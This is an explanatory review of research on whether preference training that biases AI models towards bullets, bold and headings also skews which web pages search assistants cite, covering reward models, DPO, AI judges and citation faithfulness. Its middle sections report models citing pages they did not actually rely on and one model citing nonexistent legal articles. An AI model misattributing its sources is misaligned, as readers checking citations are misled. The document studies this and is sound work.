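# Do preference-trained formatting habits bias which sources an AI assistant cites?

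## What would it mean for formatting habits to bias citations?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI Mode can search the web before they answer. They fetch a set of pages, write an answer and cite some of those pages. They don't mention the rest, even when those pages contain the same facts. Readers need the citations to check the answer, and publishers already edit their pages to get cited, so it matters why an assistant cites one page and not another.

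An assistant should choose sources for their relevance and accuracy, and arguably not for their formatting. Formatting here means the visible organisation of text, such as headings, lists, bold type and tables, with the information held fixed. Presentation is broader and also includes wording, tone and length. Formatting is a suspected source of bias because assistants often use headings and bullets in their own writing, and a common explanation for that habit is their training on people's choices between answers. If that training made them write in bullets, it might also make them cite bulleted pages more.

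### From a question to a citation marker

The usual set-up is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched for it and placed in its input. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, archived 129 searches of this kind from start to finish. In one, a traveller returning to the United States says they rarely travel and asks whether to use Mobile Passport Control, a free app, or Global Entry, a paid membership.

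The assistant, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, replaced that sentence with three queries of its own and sent them together: one comparing the two programmes, one on who can use the app and where, and one on Global Entry's fee and interview. Google calls this query fan-out. In its example, a question about a weedy lawn becomes separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

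Each query returned five results, with up to 10,000 characters of text per page. Software reduces each page to text before the model sees it. This removes fonts and colours but keeps much of the formatting as plain characters, such as a hash sign before a heading. Of the 1,750 result texts in the archive, 93.2% still had headings, 76.6% had list markers and 21.3% had something like table rows. If extraction removed all of this formatting, a formatting bias couldn't affect which pages the model cites.

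Products differ in how much of a source reaches the model. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that retrieves the full text of a page and extracts text from PDFs. With newer versions of the search tool described in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they reach its input. That code presumably determines whether a heading is kept.

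The model then has one long input with the question, its instructions, its own queries and the results in order. It can search again or start writing, and it adds citation markers as it writes. In a consumer product each marker is a clickable link, while the archived searches used a short code to identify a claim's source. Anthropic's citations include the page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of the cited text. The median search in the archive gathered twelve different documents, and the median answer cited six, using 29 markers. OpenAI likewise tells developers that a model often consults more pages than it cites.

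For the passport question, the same batch of results included two US Customs and Border Protection pages that gave the $120 fee for Global Entry. Selvam and Ghosh replayed the conversation four times, varying the text and position of one page. That page never received more than one citation marker, while the other received between five and seven each time. The pages otherwise cover different programmes, so the gap can't be attributed to formatting. But either page could have supported the fee, so correctness alone doesn't determine which one is cited.

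### Preference training and the four links

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then use preference training to steer the model towards answers that people or other models chose over alternatives. In the standard method, a rater picks one of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use many such picks to train a separate reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. They assume that the chance of a rater picking one answer over another depends on the gap between the two scores, so they train the reward model to score chosen answers above rejected ones. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly.

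Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a reward model, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Where human raters are too slow or expensive, developers use an LLM judge, a language model asked to score answers or pick the better of two.

None of these methods records why an answer won. If raters pick bulleted answers because they are easy to skim, the reward model learns to score bullets highly, along with anything else the winners had in common. The hypothesis builds on this in four links:

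1. Raters and reward models favour formatted answers over plain ones that are just as good.
2. The assistant learns to write that way.
3. The same preference affects how the assistant treats the pages it reads.
4. Its citations shift towards formatted pages.

Any of these can fail. Raters may be choosing the longer or more complete answer, which happens to have bullets. Even if a reward model favours bullets, a developer can correct for that in training or instruct the finished product to write plain paragraphs.

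The step from how a model writes to how it reads sources looks the weakest. In standard preference training, raters compare answers rather than source pages, so a model could learn to write bullets without learning to favor bulleted sources. It might still favor them, perhaps because bulleted lines are easier to reuse in a bulleted answer and the citation goes with the reused text. Or it might favor any text that resembles what it has learned to associate with a good answer. Both mechanisms are guesses, and neither follows from how the training works. Finally, even a real preference for formatted sources might be too weak to change many citations, given the effects of relevance and source order.

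An assistant might also cite formatted pages more often for reasons unrelated to preference training. For example, a short line may be easier to match to a claim. An experiment in which adding bullets to a page increases its citations would therefore support the claim that formatting affects citations, without showing that preference training is the cause.

### What studies count

In an invented example, someone asks when a town museum is free to enter, and the assistant retrieves two pages with the same facts. One contains the sentence "The museum waives its admission charge on the first Sunday of each month, but visitors must book online." The other has a heading, "Free entry", with two bullets under it, "First Sunday of each month" and "Online booking required". The assistant's answer gives the free day in one sentence, citing the bulleted page and then the prose page, and mentions booking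 in a second sentence that cites only the bulleted page.

| Outcome | What it records | Bulleted page | Prose page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation incidence | Whether the answer cites the page at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Citation count | How many markers point to the page | 2 | 1 |
| First citation | Whether the first marker points to the page | Yes | No |

A researcher would find no difference between these pages when measuring incidence, but would find the bulleted page ahead when measuring count or first citation.

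Real studies differ in the same way. Selvam and Ghosh measured incidence and count. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave models exactly two sources and recorded which was cited first. About 86.4% of the answers contained a single distinct web address and only 10.5% contained two or more, so in most trials the source cited first was the only one cited. In an answer with 29 markers spread over six documents, a page that is already cited can gain or lose several markers without any other page dropping out. This difference may help explain why Selvam and Ghosh found that structured text gains markers while Vishwakarma and colleagues found that formatting hardly matters, although the two experiments also differ in their models, source texts and editing methods.

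Some studies also measure which claim the model believes, a question that arises only when sources conflict. If the prose page gave the last Sunday instead of the first, such a study would check which date the answer repeats. The page a model believes need not be the one it cites, since an answer may cite a page in order to disagree with it, or adopt a page's claim and credit another source. Results on belief are evidence about whether formatting affects a model's reading at all, but they don't show which of two agreeing pages the model would cite.

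### When favouring a format is a bias

Favouring a formatted page is a bias when its information is no better than the alternative's. If the information is equal, as in the museum example, the reader loses little, but the publisher of the prose page loses a citation. Everyone may be worse off later if websites respond by adding bullets rather than checking facts. The bias is more serious when the formatted page has worse information. If the bulleted page left out the booking requirement and the assistant relied on it anyway, the visitor would turn up without a booking.

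In other cases, the preference seems fine. A table can show which price belongs to which product when a paragraph left it ambiguous, so a reader or a model can get more from the page. A heading may also help a person who clicks through to check a fact find it faster. So a fair test has to hold the facts fixed and make both versions equally clear about them, which is hard to do.

Google (2026) takes roughly this view of headings in the guide for website owners it announced in May. The guide recommends headings because people appreciate them, and says owners needn't rewrite pages for AI systems or split them into small pieces. This is a company's advice about its own search engine, with no experiment behind it, so it can't rule out a formatting effect even for that search engine.

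### Citation is not reliance

A cited page can support a statement without having influenced it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if, in addition, the page was among those retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page confirming it. The output is the same whether the model took the answer from the page or produced it from its training and then attached a page that agreed, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

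To test for this, they took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model that Cohere built for RAG, pasted them into other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the earlier answer had cited it for something else.

Those last two figures are hard to interpret because the test had no control run without the pasted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control and repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The control runs also cited every document that the answer already cited elsewhere, so for those documents a simple count of citations can't show whether the phrase had an effect. For relevant but uncited documents, the effect was real but smaller, from 2.9% to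 14.8% across four sets of questions. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited a passage about him. After the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger passage was still among its documents.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and the test would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points. This is a reason not to assume that rewarding answers affects the choice of citations, although the agents' training was not preference training.

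*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often models don't rely on the passages they retrieve. The researchers replaced a value in the passages, typically a date, with a false one. A model that still gave the original value must have answered from memory. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims. The rate depended on how implausible the false value was. For one model, it rose from 4.6% when the date moved by a few years to 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory still included a citation. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these answers.

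In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what triggers a citation marker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the same question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run to the other to see which ones changed the model's tendency to open a citation. Matching a name in the question to the same name in the document mattered a lot. The model's internal state at the point where it produced the answer was not among the most decisive factors.

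If larger assistants work similarly, formatting could change which sources they cite without changing what the answer is based on. For example, a heading that repeats the name in the question would be easy to match. This is speculation, because none of these four studies varied formatting, and apart from Command R+ they used open models of at most 14 billion parameters, far weaker than the assistants people use in late 2026. But it is a reason to treat "cited more" as a measure of visible credit, which is how Selvam and Ghosh describe their own outcome. Testing whether a formatted page also has more influence on the answer would take a different experiment, such as changing a fact on the page and checking whether the answer changes.

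## Does preference training teach models to favour formatting?

Preference training can make a model favour bullet points even if no rater cared about them. This follows from the formula that turns raters' choices into scores.

### How bullets get a positive score

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. If a reward model gives two answers to the prompt x the scores r(x, a₁) and r(x, a₂), the probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

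$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a_1)}}{e^{r(x,a_1)} + e^{r(x,a_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a_1) - r(x,a_2))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports one open reward model's scores for three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct explanation scored 4.48. A version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" scored 4.47, which implies that raters would split almost evenly between the two. The same wrong explanation with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics scored 4.66, which implies that raters would prefer it to the correct one 54% of the time.

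Training adjusts the scores to maximise the probability that the formula gives to the raters' choices. A feature that accompanies the chosen answers gains a positive score, even if it isn't why raters chose them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection of preference data behind many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

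Now imagine a reward model so crude that it detects only whether an answer contains a list, and adds w points if it does. Each pair that the list won pushes w up, and each pair that it lost pushes w down. The pushes balance when the formula's probability equals the observed share:

$$w = \ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

The result is the same whether lists won because annotators liked them or because the answers with lists were more complete. In the second case, a reward model that measured completeness perfectly would credit completeness, and w would shrink to zero. But list markers are easier to detect than completeness, so a real reward model probably gives them some of the credit.

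*SteerRM* (2026) offers some evidence that reward models can detect formatting easily. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, and found one part that responds to the double asterisks around bold text in property adverts and other text. The parts that detect formatting are in the early layers and are similar across reward models, though the models differ in how much they rely on them.

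The same thing can happen in DPO, which minimises this quantity, summed over all the pairs of answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\eta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^w \mid x)} - \eta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid x)}{\pi_0(a^l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here aʷ is the chosen answer and aˡ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer probability π_θ(a | x), and a frozen copy of the starting model gives it π₀(a | x). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the Bradley-Terry curve again. A smaller constant η lets the model move further from the frozen copy. If η is 0.1 and the model has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the value inside the brackets is 0.14, which σ converts to a 53% chance of the right preference.

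In DPO, the change in an answer's probability serves as its score. If the chosen answers contain more bullets than the rejected ones, making them more probable also makes the model more likely to start a line with a bullet.

### The same answer with and without a pattern

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias towards certain formats in people, GPT-4 and open models. They tracked seven patterns: length, bold, lists, emojis, links, exclamation marks and affirmative openings such as "Sure".

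They first compared the winning and losing answers in four collections of preference data:

- RLHFlow, 700,000 pairs pooled from many open datasets
- about 50,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers
- about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from the AlpacaEval benchmark
- about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled

Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose longer answers with more bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings. In the human votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. The gap was wider in AlpacaEval, at 325 against 239. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but Zhang and colleagues found no such preference in people. The patterns were weaker in UltraFeedback, possibly because GPT-4 was told to rate truthfulness, honesty and two other qualities separately.

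These comparisons can't separate the effect of bold from the effects of other features a good answer might have. So the researchers took answers that contained a pattern, removed only that pattern, and had seven preference models compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. An unbiased model would pick the version with the pattern about half the time, counting a tie as half a win.

| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
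|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| Pairwise-model (8B) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| Zephyr (7B, DPO) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

With 200 pairs, chance alone can move a result by about seven points either way, so ArmoRM's 55% for emojis may not reflect a real preference. The list column needs extra caution because the paper's breakdown of wins and ties implies 71% for GPT-4 and 82% for Zephyr, which doesn't match the summary figures. People did not take this test, so there is no human win rate to compare with the models'.

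Six of the seven models favoured bold, but their preferences for emojis and links varied a lot. One would expect this if each model learned its preferences from its own training data. Zephyr, which didn't favour bold, was trained on UltraFeedback, where the formatting patterns were weak.

A 98% win rate also doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. When two answers differ only in bold, a reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for bold will choose the bold version every time. The table therefore shows how consistently a model favours a pattern, but gives little indication of how much correctness it would give up for it.

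Zhang and colleagues give an example in which bold text outweighed rigour. Two models were asked how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous answer. After the researchers put the key terms of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one. Both answers gave the correct length, 148.51 metres, so GPT-4 switched to a less rigorous answer but not an incorrect one.

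### How little biased data it takes

To see how such a preference starts, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback after deleting every example containing the pattern. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

Without any added pairs, the reward model picked lists 51% of the time, so it had no preference. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, about a hundred pairs at most, raised this to 71.5%. At 0.7% the figure was 77.5%, and doubling the share of added pairs raised it only to 79.5%. The rate for bold started at 57.5% and rose more slowly at first, reaching 61% with the smallest addition and 88% at 0.7%. Preference data with a few hundred slightly skewed pairs is surely common, although real skews are messier because the chosen and rejected answers differ in many ways at once.

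The researchers then used the reward models to select answers and to train models. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, has a model write n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta. With a reward model biased towards both bold and lists, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

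Training increased formatting more. This experiment started from a version of the model that had learned only from example answers, and it used the same doubly biased reward model. In offline DPO, the model wrote all its practice answers before training began. In iterative DPO, it wrote new answers after each round for the reward model to score. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also scores new answers during training.

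| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The two methods that kept scoring new answers during training added the most bold text. Zhang and colleagues say this is because a model can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content, so training changes the format first. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76.9 to 80.5 with iterative DPO but fell to 73.6 with PPO.

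Preference training seems to teach models to favour formatting even without the planted bias. The paper lists two models that other groups trained from the same starting model with ordinary reward models. One used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, and the other used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. However, the starting model already used lists in more than a quarter of its answers, so it had learned part of the habit before any preference training.

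When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and the reward model trained without the added pairs, lists still became more common, even though that reward model had scored answers with and without lists about equally in matched pairs. They conclude that deleting formatted examples isn't enough to remove the bias. Lists may also have become more common because the answers containing them scored well for another reason, such as having more detail.

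### When formatting competes with correctness

RM-Bench tests whether style can outweigh a factual error. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety, each with a good answer and a bad one. They produced every answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown (the plain-text markup for headings, bullets and bold). A reward model gets a comparison right if it scores the good answer higher.

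In the "easy" comparisons the good answer has the more elaborate style, in the "normal" ones the styles match, and in the "hard" ones the bad answer has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, picked the good answer in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. Guessing would give 50%. On the hard maths comparisons, its accuracy was 28.4%.

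Length probably accounts for much of the 46.6%, though people sometimes cite the figure as if it measured formatting. Two of the three kinds of hard comparison pair a short good answer with a much longer bad one. In the general-knowledge part, short answers averaged 40 tokens (word pieces) and detailed ones between about 350 and 490. The third kind compares a detailed plain answer with a detailed Markdown one, which comes closer to isolating formatting. But the good answers to safety prompts averaged 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without. Markup alone can't explain that gap, so GPT-4o probably also cut some of the content when it made the plain versions.

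The preference isn't universal either. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the 20 best reward models on the benchmark, did better on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), so it leaned towards plainer or shorter answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's preferences carry over to the assistant trained with it. They took four reward models, each built from a different preference dataset, and the four assistants that other researchers had trained with them. When a reward model did better on the hard chat comparisons, its assistant's score on a separate benchmark depended less on style. Four is a very small sample, but the result agrees with what Zhang and colleagues saw in training.

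Researchers were still trying to remove these preferences in 2026. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets bold markers, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, among other features. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the gap between easy and hard comparisons in RM-Bench to detect when a reward model relies on length or Markdown. The bias in open reward models therefore looks well established, at least for bold. The reward models behind ChatGPT and Claude may differ, since their developers have had years to notice the problem.

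### Do current assistants still over-format?

Assistants used a lot of formatting in 2025. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) found that the average response in real ChatGPT conversations had 2.6 headings, 6.8 bullets, 1.9 numbered points and 10.6 bolded phrases.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) calls it well documented that models use more headers, lists and bold after training on human feedback, and attributes this to raters who like organised text. But the habits differ between companies. According to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT tended to bold the key point of each list item and put headers over its answers, while Claude used plainer lists. If human taste were the only cause, the models would presumably format their answers more similarly, so each developer's data and choices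 must matter too.

Developers are now trying to reduce heavy formatting. OpenAI promised "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" from GPT-5.5 Instant in its *Model Release Notes* for May 28, 2026. Anthropic's *System Prompts* lists the standing instructions for Claude in the company's own apps. The April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7 told the model to avoid over-formatting and to write reports and explanations without any bullets. Anthropic probably added these instructions because the model otherwise used more formatting than the company wanted.

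By September, Anthropic had relaxed the rule. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the instructions for two versions of Claude Fable and found that the newer ones allow lists wherever they make complicated content clearer. Breunig thinks the older rule contributed to bad writing, in which Claude packed short, bullet-like points into dense paragraphs.

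This is one writer's impression, but if it's right, the instruction removed the bullets but not the habit that produced them. The number of bullets in an assistant's answers would then be a poor guide to what its training taught it to favour. The formatting rules in the instructions that Breunig and Anthropic reproduce cover how Claude writes, but not how it should treat formatting on the pages it reads. Anthropic doesn't apply these instructions to the API, the interface for software developers, so a researcher who tests Claude that way is testing it without the rule.

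### Maybe readers like lists because lists help

Favouring formatting might be fine if it makes answers better. Headings and bold text can show readers which parts are important. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that such cues improved how much learners remembered and how well they applied it. The participants were learning from teaching materials, not choosing between two chatbot answers, but the finding makes it plausible that formatting improves answers too.

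*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also provides evidence that preference training teaches models to favour formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions with and without lists, keeping the content otherwise as similar as possible. Reward models chose the version with the list 89.5% of the time. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority favoured lists about as often as the reward models did. The study tested jargon, vagueness, length and flattery too, but the reward models' choices matched people's most often for lists. When the researchers trained the reward models to favour lists less, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% of pairs.

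So the reward models were reproducing what people chose, as they are trained to do. We don't know whether the people chose well, though. They stated a preference and gave a reason for it, but nobody checked whether the lists helped them understand more.

Zilinskas and colleagues studied a much larger set of human choices, 137,113 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous answers. They added formatting differences to a Bradley-Terry model that also accounted for which assistant wrote each answer. An answer with one standard deviation more bold than its rival had 19.0% higher odds of winning (95% interval 16.0% to 22.4%). After they also accounted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase in odds was 11.0%, which would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% for two otherwise evenly matched answers. The estimate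 for lists fell to 1.7%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

These effects are small associations and may not be causal. For example, an assistant may use bold more carefully on the questions it answers well. The researchers also removed the formatting effect from the site's ranking of assistants. If that effect were pure bias, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests of ability. For the 38 models that also appear in a broad index of capabilities, the ranking's correlation with the index fell from 0.717 to 0.703, a change well within the noise. So there is no sign that correcting for formatting ranks more capable models higher, but the test is too imprecise to rule it out.

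People also choose the plainer answer quite often. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects Chatbot Arena votes in which the person rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown. A reward model that still favours the rejected answer contradicts the person's choice, so people's liking for formatting doesn't explain its preference.

To tell whether people prefer formatting because it helps them or because they are biased towards it, a study would need to assign the formatting at random and keep the facts, their order and the length the same. It would also need to measure help separately from preference, such as by how quickly and accurately people can answer questions using each version. If people choose the bulleted version and do better with it, the preference is reasonable. If they do no better with it, or still choose it when one of the bullets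 is false, the preference is a bias. The study should cover several kinds of task, because a list suits a recipe better than an argument whose steps depend on each other.

Training a reward model to score bulleted answers higher could be justified if bullets help users read them. But if that preference also leads an assistant to cite bulleted pages more often, it could bias the choice of sources, because users may never open the cited pages and benefit from their formatting.

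## Do AI judges reward presentation over correctness?

An LLM judge is often an ordinary assistant with a special prompt. Tests of judges are therefore closer to source selection than tests of reward models are, because they involve the kind of model that answers users choosing among texts written by others. The tasks still differ, since a judge is asked to pick the better text and an assistant uses search results to answer a question.

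An AI judge rewards presentation over correctness when good presentation outweighs an error in its verdict. Much of the evidence is instead about cases where presentation settles the choice between equally good texts.

### One research idea in fifteen versions

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI judges respond to changes in presentation and substance. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3 to write 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences. Some versions changed only the presentation, making the idea wordier, grander, more confident, or more insistent on its novelty or practical uses. Others changed the substance by removing content, adding a logical flaw or adding real detail. A few changed both, such as a flawed idea stated with great confidence. The study didn't test headings or bullets, so it covers presentation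 in a wider sense than formatting.

Judges scored each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The paper reports three measures:

- The Style Bias Index is the average gap between the scores of a restyled version and a neutral paraphrase of the same idea. (The published formula also subtracts the score of a plain version from both, but this cancels out.)
- The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the stronger of two versions scored higher, for example the plain version against the flawed one.
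- The Adversarial Win Rate is how often a strong idea in plain words outscored a weak idea in persuasive ones.

These are the results for four general-purpose models that saw only the idea:

| Judge | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 86% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 51% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 2% | 1% |

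Ji and colleagues also ran two settings in which the judge received abstracts of related papers. Across all three settings, the four models averaged 0.566 on the index, 50.4% on recognition and 55.4% on adversarial wins. The last two averages are close to 50%, but I would not interpret them as chance, for two reasons.

A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that often gives two versions the same score can fall below 50% without favouring the weaker one. Llama-3.1-8B also lowers the averages, which would be about 62% and 70% without it.

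A judge can be sensitive to style without letting it outweigh substance. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, had a fairly high Style Bias Index, and its scores changed with the wording, but it nearly always scored the stronger idea higher.

A judge's index can also appear to improve while its other results get worse. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received abstracts chosen for each idea, its index fell from 0.487 to 0.202, but its recognition rate also fell from 76% to 40%, and its adversarial win rate from 75% to 42%. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an index of 0.078 in one setting but zero on both other measures, probably because it gave almost everything the same score.

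Style changed clarity ratings the most, by 1.185 points on average, followed by feasibility ratings, by 0.702. Clarity ratings arguably should change when the wording does. The change in feasibility ratings is harder to defend, since grander wording doesn't make an idea easier to carry out. But the index ignores direction, so these figures don't show whether the grander wording raised or lowered the scores.

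Some of the movement may also reflect real changes in content. Two annotators checked 320 of the rewrites and found that 93.1% kept the scientific substance. For the version with the most hype, the figure was 87.5%.

### What a factual error costs

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) claim in *Style Outweighs Substance* that LLM judges put style first. They studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares an assistant's answers with those of a baseline model. The judges rated style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and also gave an overall verdict. Across the assistants, the correlation between style ratings and overall scores averaged 0.999 over four judges.

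This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because correctness ratings also correlated with the overall scores (0.881) and the same judge produced all the ratings. A judge that favoured an answer for some other reason might also have rated its style highly.

Changing the answers gives better evidence. The researchers made one important fact wrong in each of an assistant's answers. Separately, they told GPT-4o mini to make the correct answers sarcastic or much shorter without changing the facts. The wrong facts lowered the assistant's benchmark score by 13%, the shorter answers by 63% and the sarcasm by 96%.

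The comparison isn't quite even, because sarcasm runs through a whole answer while one wrong fact leaves the rest correct. The judge in this experiment, GPT-4o mini, may also have missed many of the errors, rather than noticing them and preferring the style anyway. The user gets a wrong answer either way, but a stronger judge might catch more errors without weighing style any differently.

Feuer and colleagues also found that DPO, a form of preference training, raised the benchmark scores of three models based on Llama-3-8B by 4.6 to 22.8 points, while their scores on tests of world knowledge fell by one to two points. The judge may have been rewarding style or a kind of helpfulness that knowledge tests don't measure.

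Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles public procurement disputes, have to write a judgment on a case in an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 exam, and the official committee marked their work. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance, committee (of 90) | Substance, GPT-4o | Language, committee (of 10) | Language, GPT-4o |
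|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most over the use of legal provisions. The committee gave each of the three judgments 0 out of 30, while GPT-4o gave each 28, even though Claude's judgment cited articles that don't exist. Committee members said that GPT-4.1's work looked like a real ruling at first glance.

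General leniency explains GPT-4o's scores better than a preference for good form does, because GPT-4o also gave a high score to a judgment with poor form. Bielik, a small Polish model, wrote that judgment. The committee gave it 1 point out of 20 for construction, and GPT-4o gave it 15. Karp and colleagues didn't vary the style, and they had only three judgments and one AI judge.

Human examiners also disagree with each other. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar exam answer that three human examiners marked at 1, 7 and 8, while three LLM judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the answer left out the decisive provision. Claude Opus 4.6 noted the same omission but still gave 5.5, so in that case the difference was over how much the omission mattered.

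### Some judges resist style

Formatting itself seems to sway some judges much more than others. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and allowed ties. The share of choices for Markdown minus the share for prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

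Soumik also had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four models that favoured it. Soumik concludes that the models' preference is a bias rather than a response to better readability. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to establish that, especially since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favoured lists about as often as reward models did. The pairs also contained no errors, so they show how formatting affects a choice between equally correct answers, but not whether it can outweigh errors.

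*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured preference for Markdown by adding a bullet before a factual answer, and found that the result depended on the answer's length.

AI judges don't always prefer longer answers either. In Soumik's tests, the two Gemini models and Llama favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter version. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

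More capable judges tend to be less biased by padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a padding bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for MiniMax's much stronger models. The paper compares eight judges on one dataset, so the trend may not hold for other judges or datasets.

The newest models may even overcorrect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on judges that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Several of the cues tested made the typical 2026 judge less likely to choose the answer that had them, and these effects were much larger than any in the other direction. Perhaps newer models recognise such cues as tricks. Over two years, the bias seems to have changed more in direction than in size. The median 2026 judge changed 9.7 more verdicts in 100 than chance would produce, compared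 with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

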